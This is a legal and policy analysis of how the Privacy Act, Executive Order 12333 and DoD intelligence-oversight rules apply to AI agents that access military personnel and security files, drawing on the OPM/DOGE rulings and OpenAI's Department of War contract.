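There is a good argument that the drive has become a system of records. The test in *Henke* is whether an agency actually retrieves records by name, a practice that was missing in that case but is present here. The people asking are agency staff, unlike members of the public searching an agency's website, whose searches don't count. York's claim failed partly for lack of evidence, whereas an agent's log could show every name search. Some courts have also relaxed the retrieval test because an agency could otherwise evade the Act by filing records under something other than a name.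 One Texas court applied the Act to routine, noninvestigatory data in a single repository that could produce more than 200 kinds of report.

However, 1975 guidelines from the White House budget office, which courts often follow, treat files as a system of records only if staff retrieve them by identifier and the system has a built-in indexing or retrieval capability for doing so. Howell relied on both points. Another court held that a search function doesn't make an email collection a system of records. The office also gathered these files for general work and not to keep track of people, which counts against coverage.

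Wald also objected, on practical grounds, that if a drive can become a system of records without anyone deciding that it should, an agency may learn only in court that it has been running one. It would then have published no notice and claimed none of the exemptions that protect confidential sources. With an agent searching thousands of SharePoint sites, that could happen in many places at once.

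The case for coverage seems strongest when an office builds an agent to answer questions about people, for instance to help with assignments. The agent is then a built-in means of retrieving records by name, and its users make a practice of doing so. The case is weaker for a general assistant that occasionally uses a name as one search term among many. Neither Wald nor Howell had to consider software that chooses its own search terms. If a user asks why a training course was half empty and the agent searches for six sergeants by name without being told to, it is debatable whether the office has a practice of retrieving records by name.

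A few parts of the Act apply even to records outside a system of records. An agency generally may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, wherever it stores them. The appeals court in Washington has also allowed people to sue over an inaccurate record that led to a decision against them, whether or not the record was in a system. The major might sue on this basis if they lost the post because of the unproven allegation, but they would first have to find out that the agent had read it.

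### What the public notices disclose

An agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register for each system of records. *Privacy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), lists the required contents, including the people covered, the policies on storage and retrieval, and the "routine uses", which are disclosures compatible with the agency's purpose in collecting the information. The public gets 30 days to comment before a new routine use takes effect.

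The most important notice for compromising records is the Department of Defense's *Personnel Vetting Records System* (2018). It covers service members, civilian staff, contractors and applicants, as well as groups such as Red Cross volunteers and congressional staff whom the Department vets. The files can contain:

- mental health history and records of drug or alcohol use
- credit reports, tax information, debts and bankruptcies
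- polygraph charts and recordings
- foreign contacts, including friends and relatives
- social media posts
- keystrokes and screen captures from the monitoring of government computers

The notice's stated purposes are vetting, credentialing, detecting insider threats, and related statistics and research. They don't include choosing a deputy. The notice allows at least 20 routine uses outside the Department, including disclosure to intelligence agencies for national security work and to contractors who need the records for a task related to the system. A company running an AI agent for background investigators might qualify under the contractor provision, but it would have to comply with the Privacy Act.

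The files also describe people who never applied for a clearance, such as the applicant's spouse or live-in partner, whose criminal history may be included. These people have less protection than the applicant. The Department of Justice cites a 2007 ruling that people suing over a disclosure must show that the agency retrieved the records by their own name. If staff retrieve a file only by the applicant's name, the spouse may have no claim when an AI agent reveals the spouse's past.

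The Department of War's *System of Record Notices (SORNs)*, the official list of notices for the Secretary's office and the Joint Staff, shows that this notice replaced eight separate ones, including the one for the clearance database DISS. The shared notice doesn't give anyone access to the databases it covers. Each can still have its own access list, so the notice is a poor guide to which of them an agent could search.

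### Exemptions keep a file from its subject

The Department of Defense's *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2018) exempted the vetting system from some of the Act's requirements. The exemption mainly affects the person described in the files, rather than the Department's freedom to share them. It can let the Department refuse that person's requests to see the file, correct it, or learn who has received it.

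A general exemption is available to the CIA and to criminal law enforcement bodies, and removes most of the Act's duties. Seven specific exemptions remove fewer duties and cover particular kinds of material. An agency has to claim either type through a published rule that gives its reasons. The Department's list includes these examples:

| Material covered by the exemption | A system that claims it |
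|---|---|
| Criminal law enforcement records | Pentagon police incident and investigation files |
| Properly classified information | Records on anomalous phenomena |
| Other investigations for law enforcement | Defense Sexual Assault Incident Database |
| Background investigations, to protect confidential sources | Joint Staff security clearance files |

None of these exemptions, including the general one, lifts the disclosure rule. ACUS cites a 1985 appeals court decision that an exemption doesn't authorize uses beyond those in the published notice. The Department therefore needs consent or one of the twelve exceptions for an agent to pass an exempt vetting file to an outsider, just as it would for an ordinary pay record.

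The exemptions make misuse harder to discover. People who can't see their file can't point out that an allegation in it is false, and they may never learn that an agent sent the file to someone if the list of recipients is withheld.

### Privacy impact assessments

A privacy impact assessment describes what personal information a computer system handles, where it comes from and who receives it. It doesn't depend on how staff retrieve records, so it can cover a shared drive or an AI platform that falls outside the definition of a system of records. The law requires an assessment for information about the public, which, according to the Department of War, excludes its own personnel. The Department's standard form also covers federal employees.

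The Defense Health Agency's *DHA Ask Sage* (2025) assesses a generative AI platform for the military health system that can take in custom data and connect to large data stores. The agency says the platform may not intentionally collect personal or health information, but acknowledges that users may enter it, or may enter details that identify someone when combined. People can object to this only through the system that originally held their information.

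Asked on the form why the platform doesn't need a public notice, the agency answered only that Ask Sage "is not a system of records". That may be correct if users mostly summarize documents. But elsewhere on the form, the agency says the information is for diagnosing and treating patients, and clinicians normally look up patients by name. If they regularly do so through Ask Sage, a court could find that the platform is a system of records.

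The Department does not appear to have published an assessment for GenAI.mil, though one may exist. Its list of notices for the Secretary's office and the Joint Staff has no entry under that name either. The General Services Administration released an assessment for a comparable tool, its USAi platform, in June 2026 (GSA, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services relies on a ban much like GenAI.mil's. Its assessment for ChatGPT says that the tool isn't designed to collect personal information and that staff may not enter any (HHS, 2025).

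A ban like this shortens an assessment because, under the Defense Department's form, a system that collects no personal information has no privacy requirements to meet. A short assessment would be hard to justify for GenAI.mil if its agents can query live personnel data through the War Data Platform, because the system would then receive personal information that no user had typed in.

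## The Privacy Act: who inside the Department may look

The Privacy Act bars agencies from disclosing a record without the person's written consent, with twelve exceptions. The first, 5 U.S.C. 552a(b)(1), covers most reading inside the Department of Defense. It allows disclosure to agency officers and employees who have "a need for the record in the performance of their duties".

Consent seldom settles who may read a record. According to the Department of Justice, implied consent isn't enough, and the 1975 White House guidelines on the Act warn against open-ended consent clauses. In 1990 a federal court in Illinois found that even the release form for the SF-86, the security clearance questionnaire, was too broad. Someone who signs that form to get a clearance hasn't clearly agreed that every later supervisor, or the supervisor's AI agent, may read the answers.

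### The whole Department counts as one agency

The exception applies only within the agency that maintains the record, so its scope depends on whether that agency is the Army or the whole Department of Defense. The Department's privacy regulation treats the Department as a single agency when its components share records with each other. For most other purposes, such as a person's request to see or correct a file, each component is a separate agency.

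Courts have generally accepted this kind of sharing, partly because Congress intended "agency" to have a broad meaning. The Department of Justice cites a 2017 ruling that Army investigators could send a report on a person's crimes to the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which needed it to collect a debt. In 1990, another court let naval investigators tell the Defense Logistics Agency that one of its employees had admitted using drugs, so that the agency could revoke the employee's clearance.

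Under the Act, an Air Force personnel officer may therefore read a Navy record if the officer's duties require it, and pooling the services' personnel data on the War Data Platform isn't in itself a disclosure to another agency. But each reader must still need the record for their duties. In 2014 a court refused to apply the exception to a "Be on the Lookout" alert about a person, because the Justice Department hadn't shown why each employee who received it needed the information. A statute imposes the need requirement, so neither the January 2026 AI memo nor Executive Order 14243 can override it.

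### How courts judge need

The leading case is *Bigelow v. Department of Defense*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2000. Bigelow, a Pentagon employee with access to top-secret information, sued after a supervisor read the employee's personnel security file. The supervisor had begun to doubt whether Bigelow was trustworthy.

The court considered whether the supervisor had examined the file in connection with assigned duties and "had to do so in order to perform those duties properly". It ruled for the Department because a supervisor has a continuing duty to make sure that a subordinate with such access is trustworthy. Judge David Tatel dissented because he read the Department's own regulations as giving the supervisor no official need to see the file. After *Bigelow*, an internal rule that seems to keep supervisors out of a file may not be enough to win a Privacy Act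 case.

In *Tran v. Department of the Treasury*, an employee named Tran asked for a detail, a temporary assignment, and the managers considering the request read Tran's performance appraisal. The same appeals court found this proper in 2020 because the managers had to judge whether Tran had the right skills, and the appraisal contained information "relevant to that inquiry".

The standard in *Tran* appears looser than the wording of *Bigelow*, because a record can be relevant to a decision without being necessary for it. Agencies usually win when the reader has some official task that the record bears on. In a case about an employee's medical records, the court accepted "at least an arguable need". Agencies tend to lose when the recipients have no such task, as when a supervisor emailed staff the reasons for a colleague's dismissal and encouraged them to pass the message on. Another court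 held that quelling gossip about an employee's absence did not count as a need to know.

*Tran* plainly covers the colonel's use of the candidates' performance reports to choose a deputy. It is less clear whether it covers the major's disciplinary file. An alleged affair with a subordinate is relevant to a post with authority over others, but the colonel could have chosen a deputy without reading about a charge that investigators never substantiated. In 2008 a court allowed the Army to show a commanding officer old allegations that a subordinate had committed sexual misconduct, but the Army was investigating new allegations against the subordinate at the time. A court might still side with a colonel who had deliberately opened the major's file and could explain why, but in the example the agent opened it without being asked.

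### Routine use is a separate exception

The "routine uses" in a system's public notice apply to disclosures outside the agency. Despite the name, they don't have to be frequent. The need exception covers internal sharing, and the agency doesn't have to publish anything before relying on it.

In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), naval investigators gave a report on Britt, a Marine reservist, to his commanding officer within the Department and to his civilian employer outside it, the federal immigration service. The appeals court approved the disclosure to the commanding officer because the Reserves might need to reconsider Britt's access to sensitive information. It held that the disclosure to the employer was not a routine use because the employer's purpose was too far removed from the Navy's reason for gathering the information.

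A company that runs an AI model for the Department could receive records under either exception. The Department could rely on a published routine use for contractors, such as the one in the notice for personnel vetting files, or argue that the company's staff are doing the work of employees and need the records to do it.

### When software opens the file

No court appears to have decided whether an agency discloses a record when software reads it and no person does. An argument that the agent's search for the major broke the Act would have four premises:

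1. The disciplinary file is in a system of records.
2. When the agent opened the file, the Department disclosed it to a person or another agency.
3. The recipient was not an employee who needed it.
4. No other exception applied.

If the legal office finds its cases by the name of the accused, the file is in a system of records. The major gave no consent, and the routine-use exception is for recipients outside the Department. The dispute is then about who, if anyone, received the file, which depends on how a court classifies the agent.

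| The agent is treated as | Who receives the file | Likely result if the colonel sees only the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | The agent | A violation, because the agent could have ranked the candidates without the file |
| Part of a contractor's system | The company, if its staff can see the file | Depends on what the company keeps and who can read it |
| The colonel's tool | The colonel, if the output reveals what the file says | Perhaps no disclosure at all |

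An agent is not an employee in the ordinary legal sense, since federal law defines a civil-service employee as an individual whom an official has appointed. Treating it as one would protect the major, but the same rule would require payroll software to have its own need for each record, and it's hard to imagine a court accepting that.

The contractor provision, 552a(m), applies when a company operates a system of records on an agency's behalf. The agency must make the Act's requirements apply to that system, so a personnel database keeps its protection when it moves to a company's servers. But the provision treats the company and its staff as agency employees only for the Act's criminal penalties. It doesn't establish that they need a particular file, and it doesn't mention software.

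Some courts have gone further and applied the need exception to contractors who do an agency's work, including doctors and investigators. One held that an outside laboratory testing a medical sample "is necessarily treated as part of the agency", but another refused to treat a psychiatrist under contract that way. The exception might also cover a company whose servers process a file for the colonel. If nobody at the company can see the file, it is hard to say that the company received anything. But if the company stores what its agents read so that engineers can review faults, the engineers may have received a disciplinary file and would need a reason to have it.

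A court would most likely treat the agent as the colonel's tool, much like a search engine. Whether the Department has disclosed anything to the colonel then depends on what the agent's answer reveals. If the answer mentions the alleged affair, the Department has disclosed part of the file, even though the agent wrote a new document, because copied information usually keeps its protection. But if the answer only ranks the major last, the colonel has learned almost nothing about the file, and there may have been no disclosure even though the major lost the post because of it. The disclosure rule controls who learns what a record says, so it does little to restrict software that lets the record influence a decision without revealing its contents.

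The major might instead argue that the Department disclosed the file by leaving it open to the colonel after the colonel's part in the case ended. Courts disagree about whether open access is enough. Under the 1975 guidelines, granting access to a record can be a disclosure, and one appeals court counts "the accessing of private records" as disclosure. The appeals court in Washington, where the Act lets anyone sue, generally requires someone to have actually retrieved the record. A California court went further in the government's favor in a case against the Navy, holding that a patient couldn't sue under the Act over employees who improperly looked at the patient's medical data.

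Where a court requires proof of retrieval, the agent's log could show that the agent fetched the file. The log would be less useful if it showed that the agent had learned of the allegation from a colleague's email. The Department of Justice cites rulings that the Act doesn't cover information from sources such as office emails and rumor, even when an official record contains the same information.

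### The OPM case

The best recent test of the need exception comes from lawsuits over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to make government technology more efficient. The "DOGE agents" in court papers were people, but their access was broad, fast and only loosely connected to a task, as an AI agent's might be.

The main case is *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*. Judge Denise Cote wrote in June 2025 that, starting on the evening of the President's inauguration, OPM gave 20 people access to at least 14 of its systems, almost always with administrative rights. Seventeen of them were working on the DOGE agenda, and the other three were OPM leaders. Cote found that the unions and workers who had sued would probably win, and she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restricted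 DOGE's access.

OPM argued that it had disclosed records only to the four people whose logins appeared in an audit. In Cote's view, OPM disclosed the records when it granted access, whether or not anyone used that access. She also rejected the idea that getting data through a career employee's permissions doesn't violate the Act. OPM staff had extracted names and email addresses for a government-wide email system that DOGE staff were working on. By the same reasoning, an official with no need for a record couldn't avoid the Act by getting it through an AI agent that uses someone else's permissions.

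Several of the people had appointments at OPM but also worked elsewhere. Cote looked at what they did and who directed them, and did not consider an OPM appointment enough by itself. One person had posts at OPM and four other agencies and was probably not an OPM employee for the purposes of the exception. If so, the exception couldn't apply to that person, however useful the records might have been.

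The evidence on need came largely from OPM officials. When the acting director requested access for three engineers, he wrote that there were no "immediate plans to change anything" but they might have to move quickly. The chief information officer later wrote that the team had never needed access to two of the systems. He testified that the intention was that staff "may" need the permissions. Cote held that a possible future need is not a need under the Act, and noted that OPM could grant an urgent request within minutes. She also relied on evidence from a former OPM official who had worked on modernization at two other agencies without seeing the personal data in their systems.

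The Act separately requires agencies to safeguard records, and Cote found that OPM had probably broken this rule too. OPM had given most of the DOGE staff access before they completed its security training. It had also ignored its own principle of least privilege, which limits each user to the access rights their job requires.

On October 20, 2026, Cote made these conclusions final. She found violations of both the disclosure rule and the safeguards rule, according to Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026). Trujillo is a lawyer for the workers, but MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* describes the ruling in the same way. Cote ruled for the government on one claim, which accused DOGE itself of exceeding its legal powers. The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026)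 reports that the government also argued the court had no reason to order anything further, because no DOGE staff still had access and OPM had found no evidence that anyone extracted the workers' data. Cote has not yet decided on a remedy.

### What the ruling could mean for AI agents

If other courts follow Cote, the biggest problem for AI agents would be access granted in case it proves useful. A general office assistant is valuable partly because it is already connected to records its user may want someday. In April 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the workers, asked Cote to bar OPM from disclosing records to its employees based on a "need to be prepared" (EFF 2026). Such an order would apply only to OPM, but people challenging a Defense Department agent could use the same argument. If OPM staff could approve access within minutes, software that issues a credential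 for one task could do it in seconds, so convenience would be a weak reason for permanent access.

Cote also treated the lack of logins as strong evidence that most of the DOGE staff hadn't needed their access. Such evidence would be much harder to find with agents, because an agent that searches everything within reach creates a record of constant use whether or not anyone needed the results.

The ruling comes from one trial court and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned administrative rights over whole databases, so a judge could easily decide that it doesn't apply to an agent that inherits an ordinary employee's permissions and checks them for every file.

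### The related cases on appeal

The government has done better on appeal, mostly on the question of whether judges could block access before a full trial. Government Executive (2025) reported in August 2025 that a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, had thrown out an injunction covering OPM, the Treasury and the Department of Education. The panel reasoned that challengers who must win several separate arguments are less likely to win overall than to win any one of them. The full court abandoned that approach in April 2026, though this did not restore the injunction.

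It did so in a case about Social Security records. In 2025, a Maryland judge issued an injunction restricting DOGE's access to the records, and the Supreme Court suspended it that June. The Court gave no reasons, according to Courthouse News' *Fourth Circuit bows to Supreme Court in DOGE Social Security data fight*. On April 10, 2026, the full Fourth Circuit canceled the injunction and sent the case back. The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026) reproduces long passages from the opinions.

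The Fourth Circuit accepted that unauthorized access is a real injury even if nobody misuses the data, comparing it to going through someone's wallet. But the challengers hadn't shown that the harm was irreparable, because the court thought money damages or a permanent injunction might later make up for it. Several judges would simply have followed the Supreme Court. Six would have kept at least part of the challengers' victory, citing the Social Security Administration's recent admission that it had given the trial judge false information and that DOGE staff had violated her earlier order.

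That case is now back in Maryland, where the judge refused to cancel her order opening an inquiry into DOGE's compliance, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. Three other cases were also unresolved at last report:

- In March 2026 a judge in Washington denied both sides a ruling without trial in a suit over records at the Labor Department and two other agencies. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* explains that much depended on whether the DOGE staff were employees of those agencies.
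- A group of states asked an appeals court in New York in March to dismiss the government's appeal as moot, in the *Brief for state appellees* (2026), which describes DOGE as disbanded.
- A proposed class action over federal employees' data survived a request for reconsideration in Washington, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

As of December 2026, neither the Supreme Court nor the Fourth Circuit had issued a final ruling on whether DOGE's access violated the Privacy Act. Cote's decision is therefore the fullest guide to the need exception in these cases, but a higher court could still reject it.

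### Why the Act mostly works after the fact

The safeguards rule, the Act's main preventive tool, requires agencies to guard against anticipated threats that could cause "substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience, or unfairness" to the people in their files. It fits AI agents better than the disclosure rule because it applies whether or not software counts as a person. If the Department connected an agent to its vetting files without checking each user's permissions, it could violate the safeguards rule before the agent opened any files.

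The other provisions mostly depend on someone discovering what happened, and the Act does little to help. An agency must keep an accounting of its disclosures, including the date, purpose and recipient of each, and usually show it to the person concerned on request. But Congress exempted disclosures under the need exception from this requirement. Because the Department counts as a single agency for sharing records, the major can't use the accounting to learn which of its employees, or whose agents, opened the file. The access log may record who did, but the accounting rule gives the major no right to see it.

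The criminal penalties apply to deliberate conduct. An employee who willfully discloses a protected record, knowing that the law forbids it, commits a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $5,000. So does anyone who knowingly gets a record from an agency under false pretenses. That might cover a user who invents a reason so that an AI agent will fetch a file. Neither offense fits the colonel, who didn't know the agent had opened anything.

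A person can sue for damages, but only if the violation was intentional or willful and had an adverse effect on them. Two Supreme Court decisions make even a successful claim worth little to most people:

- In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Labor Department had put a miner's Social Security number on a hearing notice that it sent to other people and companies. The Act sets a minimum award of $1,000, but the Court held that a person must first prove some actual damages. The miner's distress over the disclosure did not qualify him for the minimum.
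- In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Social Security Administration had shared a pilot's records with transportation officials, revealing that he had HIV. The Court held that "actual damages" means financial loss, so he could recover nothing for humiliation or emotional distress.

These limits are especially harsh for people with compromising records, since the harm is often shame or the threat of exposure. The major might recover lost pay after proving that the file kept them from a better-paid post and that someone acted willfully. A sergeant whose colleagues learned of a psychiatric diagnosis, but who lost no money, would normally get nothing. *Cooper* also weakens the Fourth Circuit's suggestion that money damages might later compensate for unauthorized access, because most people whose files were merely opened have no financial loss.

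The Act doesn't generally let people get a court order to stop a disclosure. The workers in the OPM case had to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions, but only final ones. The Department's choice to connect an agent to a personnel database might count as a final decision, but one stray search by a colonel's agent almost certainly wouldn't.

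The workers won, but Cote's final ruling came 21 months after OPM granted the first access in January 2025. By then, OPM had withdrawn the permissions.

OPM has since adopted a stricter procedure, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law*. Before anyone gets access to personal data, the system's owner must explain the need to OPM's senior privacy official and get written approval. The policy also covers people who receive extracted records without logging in. The workers never claimed that the Privacy Act requires a written justification for each grant of access, so the Defense Department could adopt a similar rule for its AI agents but doesn't have to.

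## Intelligence-oversight rules under Executive Order 12333

President Reagan issued Executive Order 12333 in 1981, and it is still the main presidential order on what US intelligence agencies may do. It restricts what they may collect, keep and share about Americans, and OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Department of Defense cites it as a protection for private information. The Privacy Act applies to the whole Department, but the rules under the order apply only to intelligence work, which most AI agents that could read a compromising record don't do.

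### From the order to the manual

Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to collect, retain or disseminate information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. The Defense Department's procedures are in DoD Manual 5240.01, issued in August 2016. They protect US person information (USPI), which is information reasonably likely to identify a US person.

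*DoD Directive 5240.01* (2024) links the order to the manual and specifies who must follow them. Anyone in the Department of Defense who conducts intelligence activities must comply, even in a unit that isn't an intelligence unit and receives no intelligence funding. Intelligence here means foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Normally only a Defense Intelligence Component, such as the NSA or the Army's counterintelligence elements, may conduct these activities. Any other office needs specific authorization from a senior official.

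### Why a personnel office's agent usually falls outside

Choosing a deputy is neither foreign intelligence nor counterintelligence, so the manual does not apply to the colonel's agent, whatever the agent reads about the major. Nor does it apply to an agent that orders spare parts or drafts performance reviews.

The same applies within intelligence agencies. The directive excludes administrative work on security, logistics and "talent management" from intelligence-related activities, even when the intelligence budget pays for it. Similarly, under the manual's glossary, information serves "administrative purposes" if a component needs it to run itself and does not collect it directly in performing its intelligence activities. The examples include employees' personnel and training records. The NSA's human resources office could therefore connect an AI agent to its staff's records without starting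 an intelligence activity.

Even if the agent counted as collecting information for an intelligence agency, the order would probably allow it, because it lets agencies collect "information necessary for administrative purposes" about US persons.

The boundary depends on purpose, which a user can change with one request. Suppose a personnel officer asks an agent which employees have both relatives in China and recent money trouble, because foreign spies might try to recruit them. The order defines counterintelligence to include gathering information to protect against espionage, so the request might be counterintelligence, which a personnel office normally has no authority to conduct. It might also be ordinary personnel security, since the order separately lets the Secretary investigate employees to protect the Department. The directive makes a component's lawyers responsible for judging the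 purpose of a proposed activity, but an agent could return the names before any lawyer knew of the request.

### When an intelligence unit collects something

Suppose an analyst in an Army counterintelligence unit is studying a foreign company that offers consulting work to soldiers. The analyst's agent searches the unit's files and a repository that another organization runs. It finds a message in the repository from a captain, a US citizen, who describes large debts.

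Most of the manual's restrictions begin when a component collects information. Information counts as collected when the component receives it, even if the component doesn't keep it. The few exceptions include information that passes through a computer system only momentarily and information that an employee views in an outside repository without copying, saving or using it.

| What happens | Has the unit collected the information? |
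|---|---|
| A soldier emails the unit a tip about the captain | Yes, even if nobody asked for it |
| The analyst looks at the captain's message in the outside repository and moves on | No |
| The agent copies the message into its notes | Yes |
| The agent finds a report that another intelligence agency has already disseminated | No, though the unit still needs a basis for keeping it |
| The agent searches files the unit has already collected | No, but the rules on queries apply |

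An agent can seldom just view a message. Its software has to copy the message into the model's input, and the model uses the message as soon as it affects an answer. If the system also logs every passage the agent reads, it has saved the message, so the unit would struggle to argue that it never collected it.

The unit may collect the message intentionally only if it reasonably believes that it needs the information for an authorized intelligence mission and the information fits a permitted category, such as counterintelligence. A message about the captain's debts might qualify if the company was looking for soldiers in financial trouble, but one about the captain's divorce probably wouldn't.

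### Access, queries and audits

Paragraph 3.3.f of the manual contains the rules closest to an access control for agents. A component that holds USPI must:

- limit access to employees with the right clearances and a mission requirement
- use only queries relevant to the intelligence mission or another authorized purpose
- tailor queries, as far as practicable, to avoid returning USPI that isn't pertinent
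- have written procedures for documenting the basis of any query meant to reveal USPI in information that nobody has yet evaluated
- take reasonable steps to audit access, and periodically audit the queries themselves

The manual's requirement is stricter than any rule that binds the colonel. Under the Privacy Act, an employee's access depends on whether they need the record, whereas the manual also regulates how they search for it. If a tailoring rule had applied to the colonel's agent, a search for everything with the major's name on it would have been hard to defend.

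An agent could help with tailoring by turning a vague question into a narrow search and discarding irrelevant passages before the analyst saw them. But it might also run twenty searches where a person would have run two, and read everything they returned. The manual gives no numerical threshold for separating these cases, so a component would have to set its own limits.

The documentation rule is harder to apply because it depends on whether the query is intended to reveal USPI. If the analyst asked only about a company and the agent then searched for the captain by name, the analyst had no such intention, and it is doubtful that software has intentions in the relevant sense. A component could avoid the problem by requiring a written basis whenever a search term identifies a US person, a rule that a computer can check before the search runs.

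### Keeping and sharing what the agent finds

A unit that intentionally collects USPI must evaluate it promptly, and may keep it for up to five years if the evaluation takes that long. Units can keep some information gathered incidentally in operations against people abroad for longer, and senior officials can approve extensions. To keep information permanently, the unit must reasonably believe that the information is necessary for an authorized mission and meets the manual's other criteria. If the captain's debts turn out to be irrelevant, the unit must eventually delete the message. For the deletion to be effective, the unit would also have to find and delete the copies in the agent's notes, search index and logs.

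The sharing rules are much looser. A component may give USPI to another part of the Department, including a contractor, if it reasonably believes the recipient needs the information for a lawful mission or function. A commander deciding whether the captain should keep a sensitive job would probably qualify. The commander's staff could then put the message in an ordinary personnel folder. Paragraph 3.3.f would no longer govern routine searches there, though the Privacy Act and the folder's permissions may still protect the message. Large transfers of unevaluated USPI need higher approval. The directive also gives intelligence components an "affirmative responsibility to share" with each other and with other agencies, within the law.

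Another allowance covers a component that hosts a shared repository. Its staff may tag, process and mark other organizations' data, and access solely for that work doesn't count as collection, retention or dissemination. The host must make access to USPI auditable as far as practicable. An agent that sorts incoming files for the host seems to fit this allowance well, even if it reads millions of them. If an analyst then asks the same agent which soldiers are in debt, the allowance doesn't cover that query, so the host would be wise to use separate agent identities for the two jobs.

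### Whether "a person" includes software

The order defines an employee as "a person employed by, assigned or detailed to, or acting for" an intelligence element, and the manual uses nearly the same words. The definition covers a contractor's staff. It would be hard to apply to an AI agent, which acts for the unit in the everyday sense but isn't a person.

Whether the reader is a person or an AI agent matters less under Executive Order 12333 than under the rules on classified information, which allow access only to eligible people. Most of the order's duties fall on the organization. The order restricts what "elements of the Intelligence Community" may collect, and an Army intelligence unit receives the information whether an analyst or an agent reads it. The unit therefore can't avoid the rules by having software do the reading.

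Some of the manual's rules are hard to apply to an agent because they refer to employees. The exception for viewing information without copying it covers viewing by an employee, so on a literal reading it doesn't include an agent's own browsing. The access rule likewise refers to employees with clearances and a mission requirement. If the agent were treated as equipment, that rule would limit only the analyst, leaving the same gap as under need-to-know. The yearly privacy training for employees who handle USPI has no obvious equivalent for a model. Testing whether the agent follows the query rules might serve the same purpose, but the manual doesn't require it.

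### The 2024 guidance on AI models

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), written by government lawyers and made public that November, addresses some of these gaps. It distinguishes modifying a model, which changes its weights through further training, from augmenting it, which connects it to data or tools without changing the weights. Most of the agents in the Department's offices are augmented models.

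If either method uses USPI that an agency has collected, the agency must follow its Attorney General-approved procedures, which for a Defense Intelligence Component are in the manual. For example, the rules on intercepted messages still apply when a model uses a search tool to retrieve them from a database.

The guidance also says that if a prompt returns information the agency doesn't already hold, the agency should presume it has collected that information once someone copies, saves, supplements or uses it. An analyst who asked a commercial model about the captain and saved the answer would have collected USPI, even if the information came from public websites. A prompt that returns only information the agency has already collected normally isn't a new collection. Buying a model doesn't generally count as collecting its training data, though this depends on whether the agency can access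 the original data and has the authority and intent to do so.

Agencies should also look for ways to mark USPI in model output so that others can trace it to the model and activity that produced it. A later reader could then tell that the claim about the captain's debts came from an agent's answer and had not been investigated.

The lawyers promised to review the interim guidance every six months, but it is unclear whether it still applies. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the earlier national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". It didn't name the interim guidance, which the lawyers had written to accompany the earlier memorandum. If the guidance is gone, agencies no longer have a common answer on when a prompt counts as collection, though their lawyers could still reach the same conclusions from the order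 and the manual, which remain in force.

### Feldman's objection

Feldman, in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), argues that the manual's guidance goes wrong when an agency trains a model on protected data. The manual treats information as separate records that someone can find, restrict and delete, but a trained model contains no such records.

This argument is strongest on deletion. If the manual requires an agency to delete one document already used for training, the agency might have to discard the whole model. Feldman also argues that if the access rules apply to the model, every user would need permission to see the entire training set. Cautious lawyers would then advise against training at all, and agencies would buy commercial models they can't inspect.

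Feldman's point about queries is less convincing. Feldman thinks the query rules make no sense for a trained model because a prompt generates text and doesn't look up a record. But those rules regulate the person searching at least as much as the database, so a supervisor can still ask why an analyst typed the captain's name and require the analyst to write down a reason.

The proposed remedy is a safe harbor for models that pass tests for memorization and filter personal information from their output, so compliance would depend on what the user sees. Feldman acknowledges that no safeguard against memorization is perfect, but thinks that several together make the risk manageable. However, a model trained on compromising records, such as disciplinary files, could rate the people in them lower without revealing anything from the files, and a test of its output for personal information would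 not detect this. The same problem weakens the Privacy Act's disclosure rule.

The objection doesn't apply to most agents, because they search a database and leave the records where they are. Feldman accepts that the existing rules are easier to apply to that design, though it can be slower and less capable than a model trained for the job.

### What OpenAI's contract adds

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on February 28, 2026, quotes a clause from an agreement to supply its models for the Department's classified networks. The clause allows the models to be used for "all lawful purposes", but any handling of private information in intelligence activities must comply with Executive Order 12333, several statutes, and Department directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information,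 "as consistent with these authorities".

Critics objected that a promise to obey Executive Order 12333 adds little to the order itself. Agencies that intercept foreign communications under it can lawfully acquire Americans' messages while doing so, and a ban on unconstrained monitoring seems to permit monitoring with some constraints. Critics also objected that the government can learn much about Americans without intercepting anything, by buying location histories and other personal data from brokers. Anthropic had also questioned whether limits on surveillance would hold under the contracts the Department was offering.

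OpenAI and the Department amended the terms on March 2. The new language bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially acquired data, which addresses the complaint about data brokers. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

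The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for information that turns up incidentally. Later changes to surveillance laws and policies might also loosen the contract's limits. OpenAI argues that they couldn't, because its terms refer to those laws and policies as they stand today. However, the only policy with a version date in the published text is the directive on autonomous weapons. The clause on private information names the order and "applicable" directives, which could easily mean whatever version is in force.

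OpenAI runs its own safety software on the system, has cleared staff involved, and can end the contract if the Department breaks it. The order gives an outside company no comparable means of enforcement. But these powers may conflict with the White House memorandum of June 2026, which directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that military personnel depend on. A filter that blocked an analyst's request might fit that description. The same memorandum forbids using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so which surveillance is allowed again depends on existing law.

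### Whether any of this protects the Department's own staff

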